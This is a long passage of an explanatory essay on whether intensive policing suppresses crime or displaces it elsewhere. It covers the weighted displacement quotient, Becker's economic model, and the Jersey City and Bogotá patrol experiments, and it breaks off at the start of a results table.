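# Does intensive monitoring reduce harm or move it? Displacement, suppression and the design of AI oversight

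## What displacement and suppression are, and how they are measured

Crime displacement is the movement of crime from one place, time, target or method to another because someone has made the original crime harder or riskier. Criminologists have argued since the 1970s about how often this happens, mostly for burglary, robbery and street drug dealing. The same question applies to any authority that watches some conduct closely and other conduct hardly at all, including tax offices, market inspectors and companies that screen how customers use their AI models.

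Suppose residents of a neighbourhood reported 200 burglaries last year, and 150 this year after police added patrols. People on those streets are better off, but whether the whole city is safer depends on what happened to the would-be burglars. Some may have given up or been jailed, but others may have moved a few streets away, waited for the patrol car to leave or switched to breaking into vans. Police in Camden, New Jersey, ran an operation like this in 2005, sending extra uniformed officers on overlapping shifts into high-crime areas to counter burglary, violence and drug crime. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) records a marked fall in crime in those areas, but that fall alone did not show whether crime had fallen across Camden.

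### Suppression, displacement and diffusion

Suppression is a fall in total harm, counting everywhere the harm could have moved. A drop in harm on the patrolled streets is evidence of suppression but does not prove it.

Displacement occurs when monitoring prevents harm in one place, time or form but causes it to reappear in another. If burglary rises in one neighbourhood after police begin patrolling the next, the rise is displacement only if it would not have happened without the patrols.

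Policing can reduce harm in an area through deterrence or incapacitation. Deterrence means that people refrain from an act because they expect to be caught. Incapacitation means that the police have removed the offenders, usually by arresting and holding them. Carvalho and Guerra (2025) distinguish the two in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, a study of police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil. Police at a roadblock deter some people and catch others who were driving to commit a crime nearby. The difference matters for displacement because a deterred burglar can still try elsewhere, while a jailed one cannot, although someone else may take his place. Offenders may also keep avoiding a street after the officers have left, which criminologists call residual deterrence.

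Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, occurs when monitoring also reduces harm outside the monitored area. The net effect of monitoring is the harm prevented in the monitored area, minus the harm displaced, plus any diffusion of benefits. As Carvalho and Guerra note, an evaluation that ignores displacement overstates the total effect of an operation, and one that ignores diffusion understates it. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of an operation that prevents 100 crimes in its target area but pushes 50 into another, for a net reduction of 50. The complaint that policing "only moves crime around" is true only if the operation displaces at least as many crimes as it prevents in the target area.

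### Six ways for harm to move

A substitute is another place, time, method or provider that serves the offender's purpose. Criminologists classify displacement by what the offender changes. They usually list five forms, and some add a sixth, in which a different offender takes over. Most of the examples here come from *Displacement* (Hesseling, 1994), a review of 55 studies.

- Place: after builders fitted security devices to the ground floors of a public housing estate, some burglary moved to two adjacent areas.
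- Time: when Detroit kept juveniles indoors from ten at night to six in the morning, the afternoon's share of reported crime rose from 13% to 22%.
- Target: from 1971 every new car sold in England had to have a steering lock, and thieves turned to older cars without one.
- Method: when London post offices put screens in front of their cashiers, some robbers began to threaten staff with firearms at the screen.
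- Type of offence: thieves who can no longer steal parked cars may break into them instead or take to carjacking, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns.
- Replacement by other offenders: police arrest a street dealer, and another dealer takes over the corner and the customers.

The steering-lock evidence is fairly direct, because the proportion of new cars stolen fell by two-thirds while the risk to older cars almost doubled. The Detroit figure is weaker evidence. It is a share of all crime, so a fall in night-time crime would have raised it even if no offenders had changed when they committed crimes.

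Not everyone counts replacement as displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing limits the term to changes that offenders make so that they can go on offending, and a new dealer on an old corner has made no such change. Carvalho and Guerra follow a wider definition, which includes a shift from one offender to another. The wider definition is the useful one for judging whether total harm has fallen, because customers buy the same drugs whoever sells them.

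Different forms of displacement can also occur together. On the housing estate with the new security devices, burglary moved to adjacent areas and to privately owned homes on the estate, and vehicle thefts on the estate rose. Hesseling reports that the evaluator still concluded that the scheme had prevented more crime than it had moved.

Displaced harm can be more or less serious than the harm it replaces. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new harm is smaller, as when robbers turn to petty theft or a drug market leaves a residential street for a remote one. Malign displacement increases the harm, for instance by shifting crime onto more vulnerable victims. The London post offices are hard to classify. Successful robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, but failed attempts rose. Most of these involved a firearm threat at the screen, so staff faced some additional frightening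 encounters.

### From Reppetto's worry to its reverse

For much of the twentieth century, most criminologists treated opportunity as a minor cause of crime. Weisburd and Green (1995), in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, describe the prevailing view that chances to offend were almost unlimited and offenders were driven people, so there was little point in blocking one chance if the offender would take the next. Gabor (1981), in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis*, calls this a hydraulic model, in which a barrier deflects the pressure to offend without reducing it. Thomas Reppetto gave the worry its standard form in a 1976 article in *Crime & Delinquency*. His classification covers the first five forms in the list above, and later researchers have mostly kept to it. The worry had consequences for policy, because if patrols and locks only move crime, a city should spend the money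 on the social conditions that produce offenders.

In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd (1994) argued that two decades of looking for displacement had led researchers to overlook the reverse effect, in which crime also falls where a preventive measure does not apply. Several evaluators had noticed this, and each had given it a different name, such as "halo effect", "free bonus" or "multiplier effect". Clarke and Weisburd proposed a single term, "diffusion of benefits", and separated two causes. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how far the new risk extends. At one English university, security staff installed cameras that covered three of four car parks. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents in the year before to 65 in the year after, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that they fell just as much in the car park without coverage.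 The other is discouragement, in which offenders conclude that the reward is no longer worth the effort, even where the risk of arrest has not changed. On a British housing estate, burglars had been emptying coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The estate replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the whole estate, presumably because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter with cash in it.

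These cases show that diffusion happens, but they provide little evidence of how often. Clarke and Weisburd concede that nobody had yet set out to measure it and that every instance came from a study of something else.

Two evaluations of cameras on the London Underground illustrate how a finding of displacement can depend on the comparison used. Clarke and Weisburd cite a 1979 evaluation in which theft and robbery fell both at the stations with cameras and at nearby stations, and suggest that the nearby fall was diffusion. Hesseling cites a 1980 evaluation that found thefts and robberies moving from four stations with cameras to the 15 others in the same sector, especially the seven closest. Both findings could be true, because crime at a nearby station can fall from one year to the next but by less than it does across the rest of the network. That station would show diffusion when compared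 with its own previous year but displacement when compared with the network.

### A treated area, a buffer and a control

Evaluators therefore compare three areas over the same two periods. The treated area is where the police have added patrols. The buffer surrounds it and is where the researcher thinks crime would most likely move. The control area is further away, where the patrols should not affect crime, and it shows the general trend. The buffer is one kind of catchment area, which is the set of places, times or services in which a study looks for displaced harm.

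Without a control, a rise in crime in a neighbouring area is hard to interpret. During a police campaign in the District of Columbia, reported offences fell by 4,039 in the city and rose by 1,818 in the suburbs. If the campaign caused the whole suburban rise, displacement offset 45% of the city's reduction. The evaluators concluded that there was no displacement, but the two totals cannot show whether they were right, because they do not show how suburban crime would have changed without the campaign. In St. Louis, burglary rose for a time in areas next to a foot-patrol scheme, and the researcher attributed the rise to new houses and shopping centres. Gabor adds a subtler source of error, which he calls spurious displacement. When one offence declines, police and courts may enforce other laws more strictly, so the records show more crime even though offenders' behaviour has not changed.

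Comparing protected with unprotected people can also mislead if the two groups already differed, as they did in Gabor's own study. In a patrol zone of Nepean, near Ottawa, householders could join a scheme in which they engraved identification numbers on their belongings and put warning stickers on their doors. Before the scheme began, the households that later joined had 1.65 burglaries per 1,000 homes each quarter, against 3.64 among those that never joined. Over the next 18 months, burglars hit no member household and committed 34 burglaries among the rest. Gabor accepted that the earlier gap explained at least part of this difference, which could otherwise be read as burglars moving from members to non-members.

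Drawing the buffer takes judgement. Ratcliffe and Breen advise against a ring of uniform width, because a river, a park or a busy road can mark the edge of the area where an offender feels comfortable. Including homes on the far side adds burglaries to the buffer's count that have nothing to do with the patrols. A large buffer also dilutes the effect it is meant to measure. Weisburd and Green drew catchment areas two blocks wide around hot spots in Minneapolis (a hot spot is a small place, often one street segment, with an unusually large share of a city's crime). At one hot spot the year-to-year change was 49 emergency calls, while the surrounding catchment produced 1,116 calls in a year. If all 49 had moved there, the total would have risen by about 4%, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. A buffer that is too small misses offenders who travel beyond it.

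An unchanged count in the buffer is also ambiguous. Displacement and diffusion of equal size would cancel out, leaving the same count as if the patrols had affected nobody outside the treated area.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, reduced the three-area comparison to one number, the weighted displacement quotient:

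(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A, B and C are the counts of crime in the treated area, the buffer and the control; 0 marks the period before the patrols and 1 the period during or after them. The denominator measures success and is negative when crime in the treated area has fallen relative to the control. The numerator measures the change in the buffer relative to the control, where a positive value suggests displacement and a negative value suggests diffusion.

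Suppose that the treated area is the neighbourhood from the start of this section, that burglaries in its buffer rose from 300 to 310, and that burglaries in the control area stayed at 1,000.

| Area | Before | After | Share of control before | Share of control after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (A) | 200 | 150 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Buffer (B) | 300 | 310 | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.01 |
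| Control (C) | 1,000 | 1,000 | | | |

The quotient is 0.01 divided by −0.05, or −0.2, which means that a fifth of the gain was displaced to the neighbouring area. The patrols prevented 50 burglaries and displaced 10, for a net reduction of 40.

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by C1 makes the quotient easier to interpret. The numerator becomes B1 − B0 × (C1/C0), which is the number of burglaries in the buffer minus the number that the control's trend would predict. The denominator becomes the same difference for the treated area. The quotient is therefore the unexpected change in the buffer for each unit of unexpected change in the treated area.

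The quotient depends heavily on the citywide trend. Suppose the counts in the treated area and the buffer are the same as in the previous example, but the control count falls from 1,000 to 900. Burglary is down by a tenth across the city, so without the patrols the treated area would have had about 180 burglaries and the buffer 270. The patrols prevented 30 burglaries in the treated area, but the buffer had 40 more than expected. The quotient is about −1.33, which means the operation caused more burglaries than it prevented.

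These interpretations assume that the treated area has improved. A positive quotient means that the buffer improved too, which suggests diffusion, and a quotient above 1 means that the buffer improved more than the patrolled streets. Zero means no measurable change in the buffer relative to the control. Between 0 and −1, displaced crime offsets part of the gain, but the city still benefits overall. At −1 the displaced crime cancels the gain, and below −1 the city would have done better without the patrols.

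The proviso is essential because the quotient can be positive even when crime has risen. If burglaries in the treated area had risen from 200 to 250, with the buffer and control as in the table, the quotient would be +0.2. That would suggest diffusion of benefits, although crime went up in both the treated area and the buffer. Ratcliffe and Breen therefore report the success measure and the buffer measure alongside the quotient. They also supply simple tests of statistical significance, since the quotient has no margin of error. The quotient is unstable when the treated area has hardly changed, because the denominator is then close to zero and a few burglaries can change the result from a large positive number to a large negative one.

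In an early use of the quotient, Bowers and Johnson (*The geographical movement of a crime*, 2003) examined schemes under the British government's Reducing Burglary Initiative and found that, where burglary fell, diffusion was more likely than displacement. The Camden evaluation also found signs that the benefit had spread into the buffer.

### Harm outside the quotient

A quotient is only as accurate as its counts, which leave out any harm that moves beyond the buffer. Carvalho and Guerra point out that most studies check adjacent blocks, which may not be the areas most likely to receive displaced crime. Offenders may also cross into another jurisdiction whose police do not share their data.

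Harm that changes form is harder to measure. If A counts every burglary at every hour, a burglar who waits for the patrol to leave still adds to A. The quotient doesn't show that he changed his hours, but his burglaries reduce the measured gain, as they should. If he gives up burglary for cheque fraud, the burglary count falls and the patrol appears to have succeeded. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease on the extreme case, in which some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing. Even if displacement were total, each of those offences would rise by too little to distinguish from normal variation in crime rates. Evaluators can count other offences separately, but they have to guess in advance which ones to watch.

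Some harm is never recorded. *The Evidence on Displacement*, also from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the examples of internet fraud, which is hard to detect, and shoplifting, which shops seldom report. If an offender switches from a well-recorded crime to a poorly recorded one, recorded crime falls even though the offending continues. The guide accepts that published findings may undercount displacement for this reason, but maintains that displacement is much less of a problem than people commonly believe.

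Researchers have also checked for some forms of displacement far more often than others. The guide summarises a 2009 review by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers of 102 evaluations of situational prevention, meaning measures such as locks, cameras and better lighting that change the setting of a crime. Those evaluations contained 572 checks for displacement or diffusion, of which 47% concerned place, 24% type of offence, 14% target, 9% method and only 5% time. Displacement appeared in 23% of the checks on place and in 11 of the 31 checks on time, the highest rate for any form. Thirty-one checks are too few to rank the forms with confidence, but the absence of a rise in crime in the buffer area does not prove that offenders have not changed their hours.

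## Why some offenders move and others stop

An offender who finds police on his usual street can carry on, go somewhere else or give up. Economists treat the decision as a calculation and expect many offenders to move. Criminologists have mostly expected less movement, because offenders depend on particular places and opportunities.

### The choice as a calculation

Most economic work on the question starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from any other use of his time. Criminals, on this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The value that a person expects from an offence is

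p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain, f is the penalty in money, p is the chance of conviction, and U measures how much the person values a sum of money. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, U(Y) is Y, and the expression reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected penalty.

Becker's offender chooses between legal work and various crimes. The number of offences he commits depends partly on the chance and severity of punishment for competing offences, so substitution was in the model from the start. The same reasoning covers a choice between places once it includes the cost of moving:

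payoff = gain − (chance of being caught × penalty) − cost of moving

The offender goes wherever the payoff is highest. Not offending is worth zero, so he gives up if every payoff is negative.

Suppose a pickpocket steals £100 a day at a street market. He could steal £80 a day at the railway station or £60 at the bus depot, but moving to either would cost him £10. The chance of being caught is 10% in each place and the fine is £200, so his expected fine is £20. The market is worth 100 − 20 = £80 to him, the station 80 − 20 − 10 = £50 and the depot 60 − 20 − 10 = £30. The table shows his payoffs as police raise the chance of catching him.

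| Chance of being caught at market, station, depot | Market | Station | Depot | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | £80 | £50 | £30 | Works the market |
| 60%, 10%, 10% | −£20 | £50 | £30 | Moves to the station |
| 60%, 60%, 10% | −£20 | −£50 | £30 | Moves to the depot |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | −£20 | −£50 | −£70 | Stops |
| 40%, 40%, 40% | £20 | −£10 | −£30 | Stays at the market |

The thief moves to the station when police add officers at the market, and to the depot when they add officers at both places. He stops only when they watch all three closely. Each move still helps the public a little, because he steals £100 a day at the market, £80 at the station and £60 at the depot.

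Full coverage can also fail, as the last row of the table shows. Coverage is the share of substitutes that police monitor, and intensity is the chance of being caught at each. When intensity is 40% everywhere, coverage is complete, but the market still pays £20, so the offender has no reason to leave it.

The pickpocket leaves the market well before theft there becomes unprofitable. Once the chance of being caught there passes 25%, he expects to make less than the £50 he could make at the station. If he had nowhere else to go, he would stay until the chance reached 50%. A police commander who raised it from 10% to 30% would see him disappear from the market and might conclude that the patrols had deterred him, even though he would have kept stealing there if the station had not existed.

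Police can stop the offender with less monitoring at the less lucrative places, because a lower chance of being caught is enough to make those unprofitable. He gives up if the chance is just over 50% at the market, 35% at the station and 25% at the depot. Those add up to about 110 percentage points, less than the 120 for a uniform 40%, which fails to stop him.

A higher penalty applies everywhere at once. With a 10% chance of being caught, a fine of more than £1,000 would make all three places unprofitable without any extra patrols, so the pickpocket would gain nothing by moving. Becker found that a very low chance of conviction with a very high penalty would be the cheapest policy if offenders were indifferent to risk, but he doubted that they were. Two studies of seven felonies across American states had found that the number of offences usually responded more to the chance of conviction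 than to the punishment, and he inferred that offenders like risk. The same pattern would appear if offenders gave little thought to penalties. In either case, a heavier fine would deter them less than calculated, and the authorities would have to rely more on catching people, which is expensive. Becker cites an estimate that police and courts in 1965 spent about $2,000 for each person arrested for one of those felonies, which helps explain why police concentrate on a few places.

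### What keeps an offender from moving

In *Place-based interventions at scale*, a study of police patrols and city services in Bogotá, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) list possible reasons why an offender who avoids one street does not offend on another. The gains from crime may be concentrated in a few places, or some offenders may resist moving. Offenders may also be so close to giving up crime that a higher risk in a few places is enough to stop them, or the motive may pass quickly. Each of these would change the pickpocket's calculation of whether to offend elsewhere.

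At a 10% chance of being caught, the pickpocket gains by moving to any place that yields more than £30, because he has to cover an expected fine of £20 and a moving cost of £10. If the station and the depot yielded only £25 each, extra police at the market would be enough to stop him. Recorded crime is a poor guide to whether gains are concentrated in one place. The pickpocket commits all his thefts at the market even though the station is nearly as good, so a map of his offences would show a single hot spot but not how easily he could move. In Bogotá, 2% of street segments accounted for all the murders and a quarter of all other reported crimes between 2012 and 2015, but those figures don't show whether offenders could have gained nearly as much elsewhere.

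Moving can cost much more than a train fare. Suppose gangs control the station and the depot, and the risk of a beating raises the pickpocket's moving cost to £70. The station is then worth −£10 to him and the depot −£30, so he stops stealing as soon as police watch the market closely.

Moving costs some offenders more than others, which is one reason to expect only partial displacement. Suppose ten pickpockets work the market, and moving would cost the first £5, the second £15 and so on up to £95. When extra police are sent there, the six whose costs are below £60 move to the station and the other four stop. If each pickpocket commits one theft a day, the station lies in the buffer and crime in the control area is steady, the weighted displacement quotient is −0.6.

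Legal work can also make moving unattractive. If the pickpocket could take a job worth £55 a day to him, he would still choose the market at £80, but he would take the job rather than move to the station at £50. Becker predicts that a rise in legal income will reduce offending for this reason. Higher legal income also makes displacement less likely.

A pickpocket who goes home without money today will still want it tomorrow, but a man in a bar fight may have no wish to hit anyone an hour later. In the example, if the value of the offence to the offender falls from £80 to less than £30 by the time he could reach the station, he has no reason to go there.

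### Theories that predict little movement

Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that a crime requires a likely offender and a suitable target to meet where there is no capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would prevent the crime. The number of crimes therefore depends on targets and guardians as much as on offenders. Clarke and Weisburd conclude that, under this theory, crime should fall when targets become scarcer or guardians more common, with no threat of displacement. This is plausible for an offender who takes opportunities he comes across during the day, but less so for a pickpocket who goes looking for another crowd.

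Criminologists' own rational choice theory is closer to Becker's. In *Understanding crime displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) use the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. Displacement is likely only if another crime offers roughly the same benefits without much more risk or effort. Clarke and Weisburd apply this to West Germany, where motorcycle theft fell after the government made riders wear helmets, presumably because a thief without one was easy to spot. Thieves did not shift substantially to cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offered the thrill of a motorcycle, that cars were generally more secure and that bicycles were less useful as transport. When Britain replaced its toxic domestic gas supply with a safer one, suicides by gas ended without a substantial rise in other methods, which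 they explain in a similar way.

These explanations came after the results, so they are hard to test. If thieves had turned to cars, one could have said that cars were a good enough substitute. A fairer test would identify the likely substitutes in advance and then check whether offenders used them.

Another group of criminologists argues that crime is tightly coupled to particular places. On this account, a drug dealer depends on a corner where customers know to find him and where he knows the neighbours, the exits and the competition. He would lose these advantages by moving, which in the economic model makes the move harder or the new place less rewarding.

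*The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) was designed to test whether crime moves nearby when police target a small area. In Jersey City, New Jersey, police concentrated on one area with street prostitution and another with drug dealing and violence. The researchers chose crimes that people commit for money because they assumed financial need would push offenders to continue. They still found no sign that crime had moved to the surrounding blocks.

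Interviews with people arrested in the two areas help explain why few offenders moved. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six of the 51 people arrested at the drug site said they had moved their activities. Most offenders lived close to where they worked. One prostitute said she kept to areas she knew so that she could find someone if she needed help. At the drug site, people expected violence if they tried to sell in another dealer's territory. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one said.

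The interviews probably undercount the offenders who moved, because those who left the area early were less likely to be arrested there. The choice of sites may also have reduced displacement. The researchers excluded places surrounded by so much crime that they could not have detected any more moving in, and those surroundings might have been the most attractive substitutes. They also dropped a third site, chosen for its burglaries, because police had not carried out the plan consistently. The two remaining sites were home to trades that, unlike burglary, depend on regular customers and established territory.

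Some offenders who stayed in the area kept offending. The National Institute of Justice, the US agency that funded the research, notes that offenders preferred familiar places but sometimes changed their methods to avoid arrest. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner*, the team's 2006 paper on the same experiment, adds that the new methods were often more complicated, which could have reduced the number of offences. In the economic model, a new method is another substitute, and the extra effort it takes is a barrier to switching.

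### Passion and calculation

Blattman and colleagues propose that patrols suppress crimes of passion and displace calculated ones. In Bogotá, property crime appeared to move to nearby streets while violent crime appeared to fall. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but the fall in violent crime alone was not.

The proposal fits a common view of rational choice theory. In the textbook chapter *Rational Choice Theory*, Verbora observes that the theory is easier to apply to property crime, which people often commit for immediate gain, than to violence that does not look rational. But if people in a rage do not weigh the risk of arrest, it is not obvious why patrols would stop them.

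An experiment that Blattman and colleagues cite suggests an answer. Enzo Nussio and Ervyn Norza Céspedes ran an information campaign in Bogotá that told people how many arrests police had made at particular places. Reports of calculated crimes fell in those places, but reports of crimes of passion did not. Information about arrests affects only someone who is thinking about arrest. A police officer outside a bar can prevent a fight between two men who aren't thinking about it, by separating them or making them wait until they calm down.

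Routine activity theory explains this case well. The officer is a capable guardian, and once the two men have gone home, neither is looking for another target. Many killings in Bogotá may be of this kind, since the mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's 2015 homicides to fights. It attributed another 12% to contract killings, where a killer who is deterred in one place still has a reason to try elsewhere.

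Calculated crimes fit the proposal less well. Street prostitution and drug dealing in Jersey City were regular sources of income, yet most of the people interviewed had not moved. Blattman and colleagues also cite research in Mexico, where drug trafficking shifted to neighbouring municipalities after enforcement increased. Traffickers may have moved because they can send a shipment by another route more easily than a street dealer can take over another corner, although neither study tested this.

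Drunk drivers are a problem for the proposal in the opposite direction. They don't profit from the offence, and few people would call it calculated. Yet in an experiment in India, also cited by Blattman and colleagues, drivers avoided police checkpoints by taking other roads. A drunk driver still has to get home, and another road may add only a few minutes to the trip.

How long the motive lasts and how hard it is to move therefore explain these cases better than whether the offender was calm or angry. Anger is often brief, while the need for money usually lasts, which would explain why citywide totals for violent and property crime can look so different. But a burglar may still stop if he has no good alternative nearby, and an angry man may still move if he has been planning revenge for a month.

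### Why crime can fall where nobody has added police

Offenders act on the risk they believe they face, and Becker does not assume that they know the true risk. Suppose the pickpocket knows that police have raised the chance of being caught at the market to 60%, but not whether they have done the same at the station and the depot. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that they have, he puts the risk at each place at 35%, halfway between 10% and 60%. The station is then worth 80 − 70 − 10 = £0, and the depot is worth less. If he is slightly more suspicious, he gives up, even though the true chance of being caught at the station is still 10%.

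His mistake prevents displacement, but the benefit spreads to the station only if thieves who already work there stop too. They don't have the added burden of moving, so it takes a stronger suspicion to deter them. In the example, they give up only if they think it more than 60% likely that police have stepped up enforcement at the station.

According to Weisburd and colleagues, offenders in Jersey City did not know the limits of the operation or how long it would last, and could reasonably have assumed that police had stepped up enforcement on nearby blocks in the same way. Crime fell on those blocks, even though the researchers had given officers maps of the target areas and told them not to give the surrounding areas extra attention.

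Clarke and Weisburd describe a similar result on a fleet of 80 buses in the north of England. The operator put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The operator had taken one of the camera buses to local schools to demonstrate the cameras, and had publicised cases where they caught vandals. Children knew that cameras could identify them but did not know how few buses had one.

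Caller-ID, which shows the number of an incoming call, had a comparable effect in parts of New Jersey. Annoying calls fell by about 20% after the telephone company introduced it, although only 1% to 2% of customers had the device. A caller could not tell which households had it, so he faced some risk with every number he dialled. Owners of cars with hidden tracking devices often put a notice on the window, which protects that car but also helps a thief choose another. Clarke and Weisburd suggest fitting trackers to a random selection of cars and telling only the police which ones have them.

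Offenders who overestimate the risk in unwatched places are deterred only until they discover their mistake, which they may do by experience. Benefits can also spread through discouragement, as on the housing estate where burglars could no longer count on finding cash in gas meters. In one American city, officials installed parking meters that rejected slugs, the metal discs that some drivers used in place of coins. Slug use also fell in areas that still had the old meters. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that drivers had accepted that slugs would often fail and stopped carrying them.

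Arrests can reduce crime in nearby places even if offenders correctly judge where police are working. In the drug and violence area of Jersey City, prosecutors put 21 repeat offenders through a programme that sped up their cases and tried to keep them in jail before trial. Weisburd and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that some of the people removed from the two target areas had also committed crimes on the surrounding blocks. They did not measure how many, so their results cannot separate the effect of these removals from that of offenders' uncertainty about where police were working. Removing a dealer prevents him from offending on nearby streets until his release, whereas uncertainty can fade as soon as someone tries the next street and finds no police there.

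## Street patrols: does crime move to nearby places?

Most studies of concentrated police patrols have found that crime falls on the patrolled streets without rising on the streets around them. A large experiment in Bogotá gives only weak evidence of displacement. The researchers first reported that patrols had pushed property crime onto nearby streets, but they later softened the claim.

### The evidence for suppression

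*Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner* found that prostitution and drug dealing in Jersey City did not move to nearby blocks. The finding rests largely on more than 6,000 sessions in which observers watched the streets for 20 minutes. Direct observation suits these markets because buyers and sellers seldom report each other, and the number of recorded offences depends on where officers are working. The observations describe the surroundings of two sites in detail, but that is too few sites to show how common the result is.

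A Campbell Collaboration systematic review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers far more places. It includes 65 studies that compared hot spots given special police attention with hot spots given routine policing. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed a noteworthy fall in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller in studies that assigned places at random. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, diffusion of benefits was more likely than displacement. Because 51 of the studies took place in the United States, the review is a better guide to American cities than to others.

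The estimated size of the average effect depends on the measure. Earlier reviews used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between treated and control places by the standard deviation, a measure of how much places vary. Some hot spots have many times more crime than others, so the standard deviation is large and a substantial percentage fall in crime can produce a small d. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (2026) compares Cohen's d with a measure based on ratios. Suppose crime falls from 100 offences to 80 in the treated places and from 100 to 95 in the control places. The ratio measure divides 0.80 by 0.95 to get 0.84, a relative fall of 16%. Across 53 studies with 60 tests, the average reduction was also 16% by the ratio measure, compared with about 8% by Cohen's d.

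The higher figure is stronger evidence that patrols reduce crime where they take place, but it does not show whether crime moved. Both measures compare patrolled places with control places. If offenders moved from the patrolled places to the control places, crime there would rise and the patrols would look more effective than they were.

### How a small trial can miss displacement

Suppose a trial compares two streets that have ten robberies each. Police patrol one, and four of its robberies move to the other, which is the control. The patrolled street now has six robberies and the control street has 14, so the trial finds a difference of eight, although the total is still 20. Statisticians call this interference between units, because treating one street changes the result on another. If the patrols instead prevent crime on the control street too, which is called diffusion, the difference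 shrinks and the trial understates their effect.

When researchers study a few hot spots scattered across a city, they can ignore interference. They then look for displaced crime on nearby streets, usually within one or two blocks. J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, gives the usual distance as about 150 metres. An offender might easily walk further to a more promising street. Some studies also looked for displacement only after the operation had ended, when offenders could have gone back to their usual places.

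Even when displaced crime stays inside the catchment area, it can be too thinly spread to detect. Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gave a hypothetical example in an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. A city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each, and police patrol half of them, eliminating all 500 crimes there. Each patrolled hot spot has 20 neighbouring streets, and the crimes spread evenly among them, so 1,000 streets each have an average of half a crime more than before. An evaluator would see the fall of ten crimes per hot spot but could easily mistake the small rise on neighbouring streets for normal variation, and might report no evidence of displacement even though every crime had moved.

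Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?*, an early version of the Bogotá study, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) calculate that the median trial in existing reviews had fewer than 30 treated hot spots per group and the largest had 104. Trials of that size can miss effects of 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, several times the average effect of the patrols.

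Low power makes diffusion hard to detect too, so it cannot explain why researchers have reported diffusion more often than displacement. Blattman and colleagues accept that the existing studies have more power together than separately and that most point to diffusion, but they argue that the combined result looks more certain than it is. In one review that pooled 13 estimates of the effect on nearby areas, eight had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than one time in a thousand. Blattman and colleagues never reached that precision in their own, much larger experiment, and they suspect that many earlier researchers understated their margins of error.

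### The Bogotá experiment

Enrique Peñalosa became mayor of Bogotá in January 2016 after promising more patrols and better city services on the 750 streets with the most crime. Blattman and colleagues worked with the city to turn the promise into an experiment. With help from local police, they chose 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next, and used a lottery to decide which would get extra patrols, better services, both or neither. Over eight months, 756 segments got extra patrols. The city also assigned 201 segments, including 75 of those with extra patrols, to receive street-light repairs and rubbish collection.

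Commanders told officers to visit each of the 756 segments at least six more times a day, for at least 15 minutes each time. Location trackers showed that average patrol time on these segments rose from about 92 minutes a day to 169. The police hired no extra officers for this. They added patrols to at most two of the roughly 130 segments in each patrol area, so each of the other segments lost only about a minute of patrol time a day. Arrests did not rise on the patrolled segments, which suggests that any fall in crime there came from offenders staying away.

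To deal with interference, the researchers sorted the control segments by distance from the nearest treated one: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. Crime did not differ significantly between the two outer groups, so the researchers combined these into one comparison group and looked for displacement in the inner group. They also tracked 77,848 other segments within 250 metres of the original 1,919. With so many segments, they expected to be able to detect an effect on neighbouring segments as small as 0.02 standard deviations.

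### Testing an effect by redrawing the lottery

Streets in the crowded city centre are close to so many candidate segments that almost any random draw would put them near a patrolled one. They may also have more crime for reasons unrelated to the patrols, which could look like displacement. The researchers therefore gave more weight to streets that had been unlikely to end up in their group. A street with a one-in-five chance of being in its group counted five times as much as one that was certain to be there.

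Neighbouring streets also tend to end up in the same group, so they do not provide independent evidence. In Bogotá, the thousands of street segments were more like a few dozen clusters, and a standard statistical correction would not have worked because the clusters had no fixed boundaries. Ordinary methods would have treated the streets as separate and made the results look too certain.

Blattman and colleagues used randomization inference instead. They first assumed that the patrols had no effect on any street, so each street would have had the same amount of crime whatever the result of the lottery. A computer can then redraw the lottery thousands of times and calculate the effect that the researchers would have reported from each draw. The p-value is the share of these draws that give an effect at least as large as the one they found. For displacement from the extra patrols, it was 0.112,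 so about one lottery in nine would have shown at least as large an effect on nearby crime even if the patrols had done nothing.

When the researchers analysed the data without the weights and the redrawn lotteries, the displacement looked much larger and highly significant.

### What happened to crime in Bogotá

The table gives the estimates from the 2019 version of the study. They cover crimes reported to the police over the eight months, and the totals come from unrounded effects.

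| Measure and place | Effect per segment | Segments | Total crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
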